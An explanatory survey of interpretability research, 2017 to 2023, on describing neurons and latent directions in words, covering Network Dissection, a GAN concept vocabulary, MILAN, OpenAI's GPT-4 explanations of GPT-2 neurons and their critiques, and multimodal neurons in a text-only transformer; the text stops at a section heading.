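# Describing neural networks in words: the work of David Bau, Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Andreas, 2021 to 2026

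## Up to 2021: from fixed labels to a vocabulary for an image generator

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of numbers, often billions, whose values come from training on examples. Nobody chose those numbers one by one, so nobody can tell what a given part of the network does just by reading them. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. One line of interpretability research describes what a part of a network responds to with a phrase in ordinary words, such as "table lamps" or "bicycle wheels".

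David Bau, Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Andreas worked together on describing neural networks in words between 2021 and 2023, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bau came from software engineering and, according to an online CV, worked on Google's image search for six years before doing a PhD at MIT under the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba. Schwettmann's PhD, also at MIT, was in brain and cognitive sciences. Schwettmann is a founder of Transluce, a nonprofit interpretability startup, according to MIT News, and its chief scientist, according to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Andreas, an associate professor at MIT, studies how machines can learn language efficiently and communicate with people, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab.

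Four papers by Bau, Schwettmann, Andreas and their colleagues cover different subjects. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes in words the ways an image generator can change its pictures. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, a system that writes a description for each neuron of a vision model. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) looks for neurons that turn images into words, and *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for automatic explanations. Torralba co-wrote all four papers, and Andreas co-wrote all but the one on multimodal neurons.

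| Paper | Subject | Venue | Bau | Schwettmann | Andreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues (2021) | Directions in an image generator | ICCV 2021 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hernandez and colleagues (2022) | Neurons in vision models | ICLR 2022 | yes | yes | yes |
| Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) | Multimodal neurons | ICCV 2023 workshop | yes | yes | no |
| Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) | FIND, a test for explanations | NeurIPS 2023 | yes | yes | yes |

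ICCV is a computer vision conference; ICLR and NeurIPS are machine learning conferences. In an August 2021 blog post, *Assistant Professor at NEU Khoury*, Bau (2021) announced a move to Northeastern University in Boston for the fall of 2022. Bau spent the year in between as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, according to the CV. The 2021 paper lists Bau at MIT, and the 2022 paper already lists Northeastern.

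### Neurons and a fixed list of labels

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of numbered neurons, or units. For each input, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. In the convolutional networks common in computer vision, a neuron outputs a grid of activations, one for each location in the image, so a researcher can see where the neuron responds and how strongly. The inputs, or parts of inputs, that activate a neuron most strongly form its exemplar set. If most of the image patches in the set show lampshades, "lamps" is a reasonable guess at a description of the neuron.

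An exemplar set is evidence about what activates a neuron. To find out what the rest of the network uses the neuron for, researchers use ablation, which means setting the neuron's output to zero and seeing what the network does worse. A neuron can respond selectively to lamps even if the network classifies rooms just as well without it.

For a few neurons, a person can look through the exemplar sets and write down what the patches have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a calculation instead in *Network Dissection*. They first merged several existing image collections into one, called Broden, in which people had outlined more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The calculation then runs in four steps for each neuron.

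1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed.
2. Scale the neuron's grid up to the size of the image and mark every region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked regions with the outlined ones by intersection over union: the area that the two share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, summed over the data set.
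4. Give the neuron the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the neuron's regions and the outlined lamps each covered 100 pixels and shared 10 of them, the score would be 10/190, or about 0.05, and the neuron would count as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues used the number of such detectors mainly to compare whole networks, and they report that the ranking stayed the same at other thresholds.

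They also showed raters 15 image patches per neuron and asked whether a label described most of them. For neurons in the image classifier AlexNet that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. Raters accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to the list of labels, which had too few colours and textures to describe what those neurons respond to.

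That explanation points to a limit that no better threshold would remove, because the calculation can only pick the best item on a list or give no answer. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a low score can mean either that the neuron responds to nothing a person would recognise or that it responds to something recognisable that nobody outlined. An unlisted concept may also get the label of something that overlaps with it. People described one AlexNet neuron as responding to horizontal lines, but the calculation labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as a window detector, but the calculation labelled it "chequered". A longer list helps only with concepts that someone has already thought of and outlined in many images. The method is therefore unsuitable for finding out whether a network has learned something unexpected, which Hernandez and colleagues later gave as a reason for abandoning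 fixed lists.

In another experiment in the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This keeps all of the layer's information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of many. The number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. At least for the concepts on their list, individual neurons were much more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Anyone who wants to describe combinations in words therefore has to search for good ones, because a random combination will seldom match a concept.

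### Directions in an image generator

The 2021 paper set out to describe combinations in a network that makes images instead of classifying them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, only the generator is of interest. It turns a vector z, a list of numbers that can be drawn at random, into an image G(z). The space of all such vectors is the generator's latent space. Schwettmann and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator that also takes a class name as input and was trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

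Two nearby points in latent space tend to give similar pictures, so a picture can be edited by moving its point. A direction d is a vector to add to z, and a number α sets how far to move. The edited picture is G(z + αd). Earlier researchers had found, for example, a direction in a generator of bedrooms that turns on the indoor lighting for most starting points.

Researchers had found such directions in two ways, and neither satisfied Schwettmann and colleagues. A researcher who knows the concept in advance and has a classifier for it can use the classifier to guide the search, but then the vocabulary is as fixed as the one in Network Dissection. (By 2018, Bau and others had applied Network Dissection to GANs, where the labels were again limited to those of an existing model for outlining objects.) The other way was to find directions statistically. GANSpace, the best-known method of this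 kind, takes the principal components of the generator's early layers, which are the directions along which their activations vary most. These are not necessarily the changes a person would notice, and its developers had labelled only a handful of them after finding them.

The 2021 paper reverses the usual order by first collecting directions without any concept in mind, then asking people what they saw and working out the concepts from their answers.

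Random directions would work poorly for this because they tend to change many things at once, from the layout of the scene to the grain of a wall. Schwettmann and colleagues instead searched for directions they call layer-selective. They chose a layer of the generator and recorded its activations for z and for z + d. Starting from a random d, they used gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, to minimize the squared difference between the two sets of activations. They kept the length of d at 1, since otherwise the best solution would be d = 0. The resulting direction leaves the chosen layer's activations nearly unchanged. Different layers control different levels of detail, with finer features in later layers, so keeping one layer nearly constant reduces the number of things that change in the picture.

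They repeat the search layer by layer, working backward from the last. Each new direction must be orthogonal (at right angles) to those already chosen for later layers, which limits near-copies of the same change. They add a final batch, orthogonal to all the others, to cover kinds of change that the procedure would otherwise exclude.

They had 1,280 directions, 20 for each of 64 starting points, and applied each one with α = 6 in four scene classes: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor marketplaces). Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw the pictures before and after each change and described the difference in a sentence or two, for six cents a time. This gave 5,120 descriptions, one for each pair of pictures. One worker wrote that a street had become livelier, with more people and a bluer sky. Another noticed snow and eerie dark clouds over a cottage.

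To test whether the search produced better material than the alternatives, Schwettmann and colleagues gathered ten descriptions for each of 600 layer-selective directions and compared them with descriptions of equal numbers of GANSpace and random directions. The descriptions of layer-selective directions contained the most different words, with 3,156 against 2,975 for GANSpace and 2,316 for random directions.

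Agreement between the people who described the same direction is harder to judge. BLEU, which counts shared words and word sequences, was lowest for the layer-selective directions, at 7.17, compared with 8.24 for GANSpace and 8.86 for random directions. BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close two texts are in meaning, was highest for the layer-selective directions, at 0.393, compared with 0.343 for GANSpace and 0.375 for random directions. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that people saw the same change but described it in different words. The scores fit that explanation, but the BERTScore lead over random directions is only 0.018, with no margin of error given, and random directions scored higher than GANSpace on both measures. The variety of the descriptions is stronger evidence for layer-selective directions than the agreement between them.

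### One direction for each word

A description like the one of the snowy cottage names several changes at once. To build a vocabulary from such descriptions, Schwettmann and colleagues had to work out which part of a direction corresponds to each word.

They first cleaned the text, using software to correct the spelling, reduce words to their base forms and drop those that only name the setting, such as "image" or "lake". A simple script picked out phrases such as "less green" and assigned them to the opposite direction. The text for the snowy cottage became "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold". This left 2,800 distinct terms across the four classes, of which 1,372 appeared more than once and 122 appeared in every class. Among the terms used more than 20 times, about half were attributes, such as colours or "warmer", a third were objects, and the rest related to geometry,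 such as "angle" or "background".

The next step assumes that meanings add up, so that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of a direction for "tall", one for "red" and one for "building". Let W be a table with a row for each description and a column for each word, holding a 1 where the word occurs in the description and a 0 elsewhere. Let D hold the annotated directions, one per row, and let E hold the unknown directions of the single words. If meanings add up, WE should come close to D. Ridge regression finds the E that makes ‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖² as small as possible, where the second term is a penalty on long vectors and λ sets its weight. The solution is

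E = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀD,

with I the identity matrix.

In an invented two-dimensional example with λ = 0, people describe the direction (1, 1) as "snow, dark" and the direction (1, 0) as "snow". The formula then gives "snow" the direction (1, 0) and "dark" the remainder, (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), even though nobody described a direction as "dark" alone.

Schwettmann and colleagues set λ to 100, a penalty that would outweigh the data from only two descriptions. "Dark" would come out as a tiny vector pointing almost exactly along (1, 1), so it would still include the effect of "snow". To separate the words, the method needs each one to appear many times alongside different words. With 1,280 descriptions per scene class, it can do this for frequent words, but not for two rare words that mostly appear together.

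The resulting vocabulary includes concepts unlikely to appear on a list of objects and textures. On their project page, Schwettmann and colleagues show a direction that makes a market more "festive" by adding people and decorations, and another that makes a kitchen more "welcoming" by adding chairs and supplies. Subtracting a direction often works too. For example, subtracting "winter" from a scene gives spring, and subtracting blue gives orange.

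### Could people recognise the words?

Hand-picked examples can make a method look better than it is, so Schwettmann and colleagues tested the vocabulary in three experiments with crowd workers. In each, a worker saw an original picture, a word and four edited versions of the picture. One version used the direction for that word, and the other three used other directions from the vocabulary. The worker had to pick the version that matched the word, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One experiment used new starting points, one used new classes of scene, and one used new combinations of two words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the vocabulary from each class.

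| What was new | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, same class | 60 | 76 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Class of scene | 37 | 39 | 43 | 37 | 39 |
| Pair of words | 40 | 44 | 51 | 41 | 44 |

The 66% on new images is the paper's best evidence that a direction worked out from some pictures of lakes usually makes a recognisable change to another lake. Two other results support this. A linear classifier trained to tell the addition of a frequent word from the addition of some other word was right in 73% to 80% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. *Supplemental Materials for Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* reports that when Schwettmann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on a version of BigGAN trained on ImageNet, another large photograph collection, workers chose correctly about 61% of the time for both barns and lakes.

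People recognised some kinds of word far more often than others. Among the 20 most frequent words in each class, they recognised attributes 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometry 47%. Nearly all of those attributes describe colour or light. In kitchens, every worker picked out "blue", "red" and "brown", while "wall", "table" and "angle" scored 13%, which is below chance. Much of the measured success therefore comes from colour, which is easy to spot among four pictures.

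Schwettmann and colleagues also report that people recognised 94% of the words more often than they would have by guessing. However, each word was judged only 15 times, so four correct answers were enough to count as better than guessing. A direction with no visible connection to its word would get at least four by luck a little over half the time. The 94% is still far more than luck alone would produce, but it does not mean that 94% of the individual words work.

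The results across scene classes are weaker. People recognised the target concept 39% of the time on average, and none of the four vocabularies got above 43%, so Schwettmann and colleagues are wrong to write that people still recognised it "a majority of the time". This is better than guessing, and some words carried over well, especially those that people had used for both classes. One was "snow", which the generator could add to a medina although its training photographs of medinas had none.

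For pairs of words, Schwettmann and colleagues averaged the two words' directions, testing 50 random combinations. The 44% accuracy does not establish that people generally saw both changes. Two of the three wrong pictures each showed the change for one of the two words, so a worker who could make out only one change, and guessed between the two pictures that had it, would be right 50% of the time. When workers chose wrongly, they did lean towards these half-right pictures. They did about as well on pairs of words that had never occurred together in a description as on pairs that had, which supports the idea that directions combine freely, though accuracy was low in both cases.

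The method assumes that the meanings of words add up. Schwettmann and colleagues call this a simplification and give the standard objection, that "red" is a different colour in "red hair" and in "red brick". The regression can't distinguish the two because W records only which words occur. A description of dark clouds over bright snow would have the same row as one of bright clouds over dark snow. The meaning of "brighter" also varies between classes, since a kitchen gets brighter with more lamps and a cottage with more sun. A vocabulary learned from kitchen scenes does worse on lake scenes, as expected if a word's direction depends on the scene.

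The averages don't show how much of the drop from 66% to 39% comes from this, because some words can't apply in the new setting. For example, no direction will add convincing kitchen appliances to an image of a lake. The tests support a narrower form of the assumption, that adding up single words is a usable approximation within one kind of scene, above all for colour and light.

The vocabulary was not limited to a fixed list, but it depended on paid descriptions. Schwettmann and colleagues bought 5,120 descriptions covering four of the generator's 365 scene classes, and a different generator would have needed a new set.

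## 2022: MILAN writes a description for each neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, by Hernandez and colleagues, introduces MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). The team paid for human descriptions once and used them to train MILAN, which can describe neurons in other networks.

### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN starts from a neuron's exemplar set. In the paper, this is 15 images, each with a mask marking the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 1%.

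The obvious next step would be to train a captioning model on such sets and take the likeliest caption. Hernandez and colleagues argue that this gives descriptions that are true but too general, because people's own descriptions often are. For a neuron in AlexNet that responds to text on screens, for example, the human description was just "text". They wanted descriptions that tell a neuron apart from its neighbours, so they chose a different quantity to maximize, the pointwise mutual information between a description d and an exemplar set E:

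pmi(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d).

Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person who sees the exemplar set would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about an arbitrary neuron. The difference measures how much more likely the description becomes once the images are known. The description "objects" may fit the images perfectly and still score badly, because it fits most other neurons too.

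Hernandez and colleagues used two trained models to estimate the probabilities. For p(d|E), they adapted the captioning model Show, Attend and Tell, which normally describes one whole image. In their version, an image classifier turns each of the 15 images into a list of numbers, based mainly on the region inside the mask. A second network then writes the description word by word, recalculating at each word how much weight to give each image. For p(d), they trained a small language model on the text of the descriptions alone.

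Maximizing the formula directly produces broken English, because subtracting log p(d) in full punishes common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore made two changes. They generate 50 candidates by beam search, which builds sentences one word at a time and keeps only the most probable ones, using p(d|E) alone. Then they rerank the candidates by

log p(d|E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

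To see what the subtraction does, suppose that a generic label has p(d|E) = 0.20 and p(d) = 0.10, and a specific one has p(d|E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.001. An ordinary captioning model would choose the generic label, which is twice as probable given the images. With λ = 0.2 and natural logarithms, the generic label scores −1.61 + 0.46 = −1.15 and the specific one scores −2.30 + 1.38 = −0.92, so the specific label wins. This λ gives only a mild preference for rare descriptions. A description half as probable as its rival given the images must be more than 2⁵ = 32 times rarer in general to score higher, and here it is 100 times rarer. The reranking can only choose among descriptions that the beam search produced.

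The training data, called MILANNOTATIONS, cover about 20,000 neurons in seven networks: two versions each of the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet152 and of the generator BigGAN, plus DINO, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). For each exemplar set, three Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a one-sentence description, for a total of about 60,000. They earned eight cents per description and had to summarize everything in the highlighted regions, whether one thing or several.

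### Agreement with people

To compare MILAN with older methods, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all the networks but one and had it describe the neurons of the one left out. They also tested Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations (a 2020 method by Jesse Mu and Andreas that combines concepts from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not") and plain captioning, which is MILAN without the subtraction. They used BERTScore to measure how close each method's descriptions came to the human ones.

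| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The plain captioning column is the fairest comparison for MILAN, since both were trained on the same descriptions. MILAN scores higher on all four networks, though by only 0.01 on the last. The older methods are at a disadvantage because of their output format, since BERTScore compares their single word or logical formula with an English phrase.

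MILAN did worse when the training networks differed more from the test network. It scored about 0.5 on unseen neurons of a BigGAN after training on other neurons from the same network. It scored 0.34 on BigGAN when trained only on classifiers, and 0.27 on classifiers when trained only on BigGAN, which was not far above Network Dissection. It scored 0.28 when trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet152, and 0.34 when trained on convolutional networks and tested on the vision transformer.

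The paper's appendix reports that people who described the same neuron agreed with each other only at 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network, so MILAN's descriptions were closer to the human ones than those were to each other. This may be because a short, generic phrase can be fairly close to three descriptions that are far from one another. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words against the workers' 4.5, and in these tests it used about 1,000 different words where the workers had used 4,600. The result can hardly mean that MILAN understands neurons better than people do. Hernandez and colleagues call this part of the paper a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful.

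MILAN's descriptions were sometimes wrong or incomplete. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, used vague phrases like "similar color patterns" for things absent from its training data, and sometimes described the background instead of the highlighted region. For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes.

### Three uses for the descriptions

In the first of three applications, Hernandez and colleagues asked which kinds of neuron matter most to a classifier. They had MILAN describe the neurons of ResNet18, ranked the neurons by features of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives, and ablated them in that order, 2% at a time. Accuracy fell much faster than under random ablation when they started with the neurons whose descriptions had the most adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly than under random ablation when they started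 with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "animals, vehicles, and vases".

The "animals, vehicles, and vases" neuron also led Hernandez and colleagues to a weakness in the network. The neuron feeds strongly into the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep", and when the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the result as an amphibian.

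The result about adjectives is harder to interpret. Neurons described with adjectives are most common in the early layers, which all later layers depend on, while the random neurons came from all layers. The damage may therefore be due more to where the neurons are than to what they respond to.

The audit covered 12 models that other researchers had trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues searched MILAN's descriptions of the models' neurons for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", then checked the matching neurons by eye, using exemplar sets of unblurred images. They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, against 213 in the same kinds of model trained on ordinary ImageNet, so blurring reduced the number by a third. Some seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. Both counts are probably too low, because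 checking by eye removes false alarms but can't recover face neurons that MILAN described in other words.

The third application is the best evidence that the descriptions are useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on images from ten classes, with the class name written in the corner of half the images. They then tested it on images with a randomly chosen, usually wrong, class name in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without writing, so the network had learned to rely on the text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues deleted these one after another, starting with those whose removal did least harm on ordinary validation images. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, whatever their description,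 raised accuracy by less than one point, so the descriptions added information that the ordering alone did not provide.

The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because choosing to stop at 13 neurons requires testing on the misleading images. Someone with only the validation images would have stopped at eight neurons and gained 3.1 points, a little over a quarter of the accuracy lost to the misleading text. The order of deletion may also have limited the gain. Half the validation images presumably carried a correct label, as in training, so deleting the neurons most useful for reading it would lower validation accuracy, and those neurons would therefore be deleted last.

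### What the strongest activations leave out

MILAN bases its description of a neuron on only 15 images. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already shown that such a sample can be badly misleading. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at the ten that activated each neuron most. On text from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

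Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the 25 neurons they examined. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. They recommend checking any interpretation on several data sets. They studied only text and left it to others to look for the same illusion in images.

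Hernandez and colleagues cite this work and concede the point, calling their descriptions "partial and potentially noisy characterizations of neuron function" that can't replace expert review. Such descriptions are good enough for the experiment with misleading text, where they only need to lead to some of the right neurons. They are less adequate for an audit, because the harm may come from something the description left out.

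In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) later ablated each neuron of the classifier ResNet-50 and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 15 most strongly activating images, which MILAN would use, accounted on average for 0.258% of a neuron's total effect. That is more than eight times their share of the 50,000 images, so strong activations matter more than weak ones, but the top 10% of images still accounted for only 31% of the effect. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also, at lower activations, to dogs, which a description written from its top images would omit.

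### OpenAI has GPT-4 explain GPT-2

In May 2023 a team at OpenAI took up the same task for a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to explain 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

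1. Run 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each (words or pieces of words) through GPT-2 and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation values, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some new excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulation.
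4. Score the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

The first two steps, taking the strongest activations and describing in free text what they have in common, closely resemble MILAN, as Oikarinen and Weng also remark. But GPT-4 could do this from a few examples in the prompt, so nobody had to buy 60,000 descriptions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* later took the same approach to vision models with Describe-and-Dissect, a method that needs no labelled training data. OpenAI's procedure also lacks MILAN's penalty for generic descriptions, and according to the contributions statement, Leo Gao, a member of the team, noticed that the explanations were "overly broad".

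OpenAI's team may have known about MILAN, which had been public for more than a year, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they built on it. Their contributions statement credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with simulation, and neither it nor the acknowledgments mention MILAN. Later work on language models mostly starts from OpenAI's version. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes most automated interpretability (the use of AI models to explain other AI models) as building on the procedure of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI.

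Simulation was the larger departure because it tests whether a description predicts what the neuron does, while MILAN's BERTScores measure whether the description resembles what a person would write. OpenAI's blog post, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" of explanations scored badly. When Lee and colleagues reran the procedure on random neurons, with a weaker model doing the simulation, the average score was about 0.12.

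The neurons themselves may be part of the problem, since many respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are easier to explain, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. In *Automated Interpretability*, class notes on the website of Bau's laboratory, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that this raised the average score in one layer from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for directions. A large gain was to be expected, because the procedure adjusts each direction to raise this score.

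Oikarinen and Weng brought simulation back to vision, replacing GPT-4 with SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image. They compared SigLIP's estimates with the real activations on 10,000 images. For ResNet-50, MILAN's descriptions reached a correlation of 0.092, below Network Dissection's 0.124. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which describes a neuron as a weighted list of concepts, reached 0.377, but they had fitted the weights to predict activations. This fitting doesn't affect the comparison between the two older methods, which rank in the opposite order in the BERTScore table. MILAN may be at some disadvantage because it describes regions and SigLIP judged whole images. Still, a description can be close to what people would write but predict the neuron's activations less well than a one-word label.

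### Are the best explanations right?

A high simulation score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron activates on the inputs its explanation covers, and whether it also activates on inputs the explanation leaves out.

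To test whether neurons activate on text that fits their explanations, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each into a sentence. The neurons activated on 64% of them. To test whether the explanations cover the text that activates the neurons, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. It did for 50%. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56, whereas explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. The explanations therefore contain real information, but even the best-scoring ones are often wrong. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in one of the test sentences.

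Huang and colleagues explain how simulation misses such errors. The score is based on ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" occurs in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%. Otherwise, an explanation that is half wrong can get a perfect score. This kind of simulation has the same problem as top-activating examples, since they make up half the test.

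Some explanations are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons in the way the explanations imply. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran tests of this type on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.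 Neurons chosen by explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the failure may come from trying to explain neurons one at a time. MILAN's experiment with misleading text had deleted neurons in groups. Huang and colleagues cite MILAN as one of the few projects that checked descriptions against a model's behaviour through ablation or editing.

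## 2023: neurons that turn images into words, and a test for automatic explanations

MILAN and OpenAI's procedure both describe what activates a neuron. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann and colleagues instead described what a neuron adds to a language model's output. They could get this description, a list of words, from the neuron's weights, without using human descriptions or a second model to write one.

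Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI had already found neurons that connect pictures and words, which they described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One of its neurons responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic book hero Spider-Man, according to OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*. Such neurons are not very surprising in CLIP, since it learned from images and text together. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for them in a language model that had learned from text alone. They compare its situation to one that William Molyneux described to the philosopher John Locke in 1688, when he asked whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch.

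### A language model that had never seen an image

The model came from Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. It joins two networks that were trained separately. BEIT, the image encoder, was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, without any text. GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, was trained only on text. Merullo and colleagues left both unchanged and trained a single linear layer between them on about three million captioned images.

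BEIT divides an image into 196 patches and turns each one into 1,024 numbers. The linear layer converts each patch's numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J uses for a word. GPT-J then receives the 196 vectors followed by the words "A picture of" and writes the rest of the caption.

The captions tend to be roughly right but wrong in detail. Merullo and colleagues found that captions for pictures of animals named the right animal 13% of the time with BEIT as the encoder, against 59% with CLIP. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually similar to the right one. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, BEIT scored 22.3 and CLIP 54.9 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Schwettmann and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe BEIT's captions on COCO as "on par" with CLIP's.

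### Scoring the neurons and reading their words

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, about 459,000 in all, so ablating them one by one for every image would take far too long. Schwettmann and colleagues used an estimate instead. They took the first noun c in the caption and its logit y, the score GPT-J gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. A neuron's attribution score at an image patch is

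g = Z · ∂y/∂Z,

where Z is the neuron's value at that patch (before the layer's nonlinear step) and the gradient ∂y/∂Z measures how fast the logit rises as Z rises. If Z is 2 and the gradient is 0.005, the score is 0.01, meaning that setting the neuron to zero should lower the logit by about 0.01. This would be exact if the logit changed in a straight line with Z. It usually doesn't, and Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic. Its advantage is that one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the neurons at once.

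The next step is to find which words a high-scoring neuron promotes. GPT-J keeps a running vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, its output weights, multiplied by its activation. At the end, GPT-J multiplies the running vector by a large table to get a logit for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied the neuron's output weights by this same table and took the ten highest results. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, these include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". For neuron 9058 in layer 12, which is most active on parts of images that show water, they include "swimming", "fishes" and "water". The method assumes that the table gives meaningful results for a vector from any layer, although later layers may transform that vector first.

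They checked whether the words fit the images using CLIPScore, which relies on CLIP to measure how well a text matches a picture. The neurons' words averaged 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired images and neurons at random. GPT-J's own captions scored 23.62, but that comparison favours the neurons, because the neurons' figure uses the maximum for each image. In all 12 object categories tested, the neurons' active regions also overlapped with the object more than those of random neurons from the same layers, by the measure Network Dissection uses.

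These results cover only neurons whose words were readable. Schwettmann and colleagues required at least seven of the ten to be English words of three or more letters, which removed half of the high-scoring neurons. The supplement shows some of the others. Neuron 15864 in layer 9, for example, ranks among the top 20 for several unrelated photographs, and its list includes "lihood" and "Advertisements". Such neurons may matter a great deal to the caption, but this method can't show how.

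### What happens without these neurons

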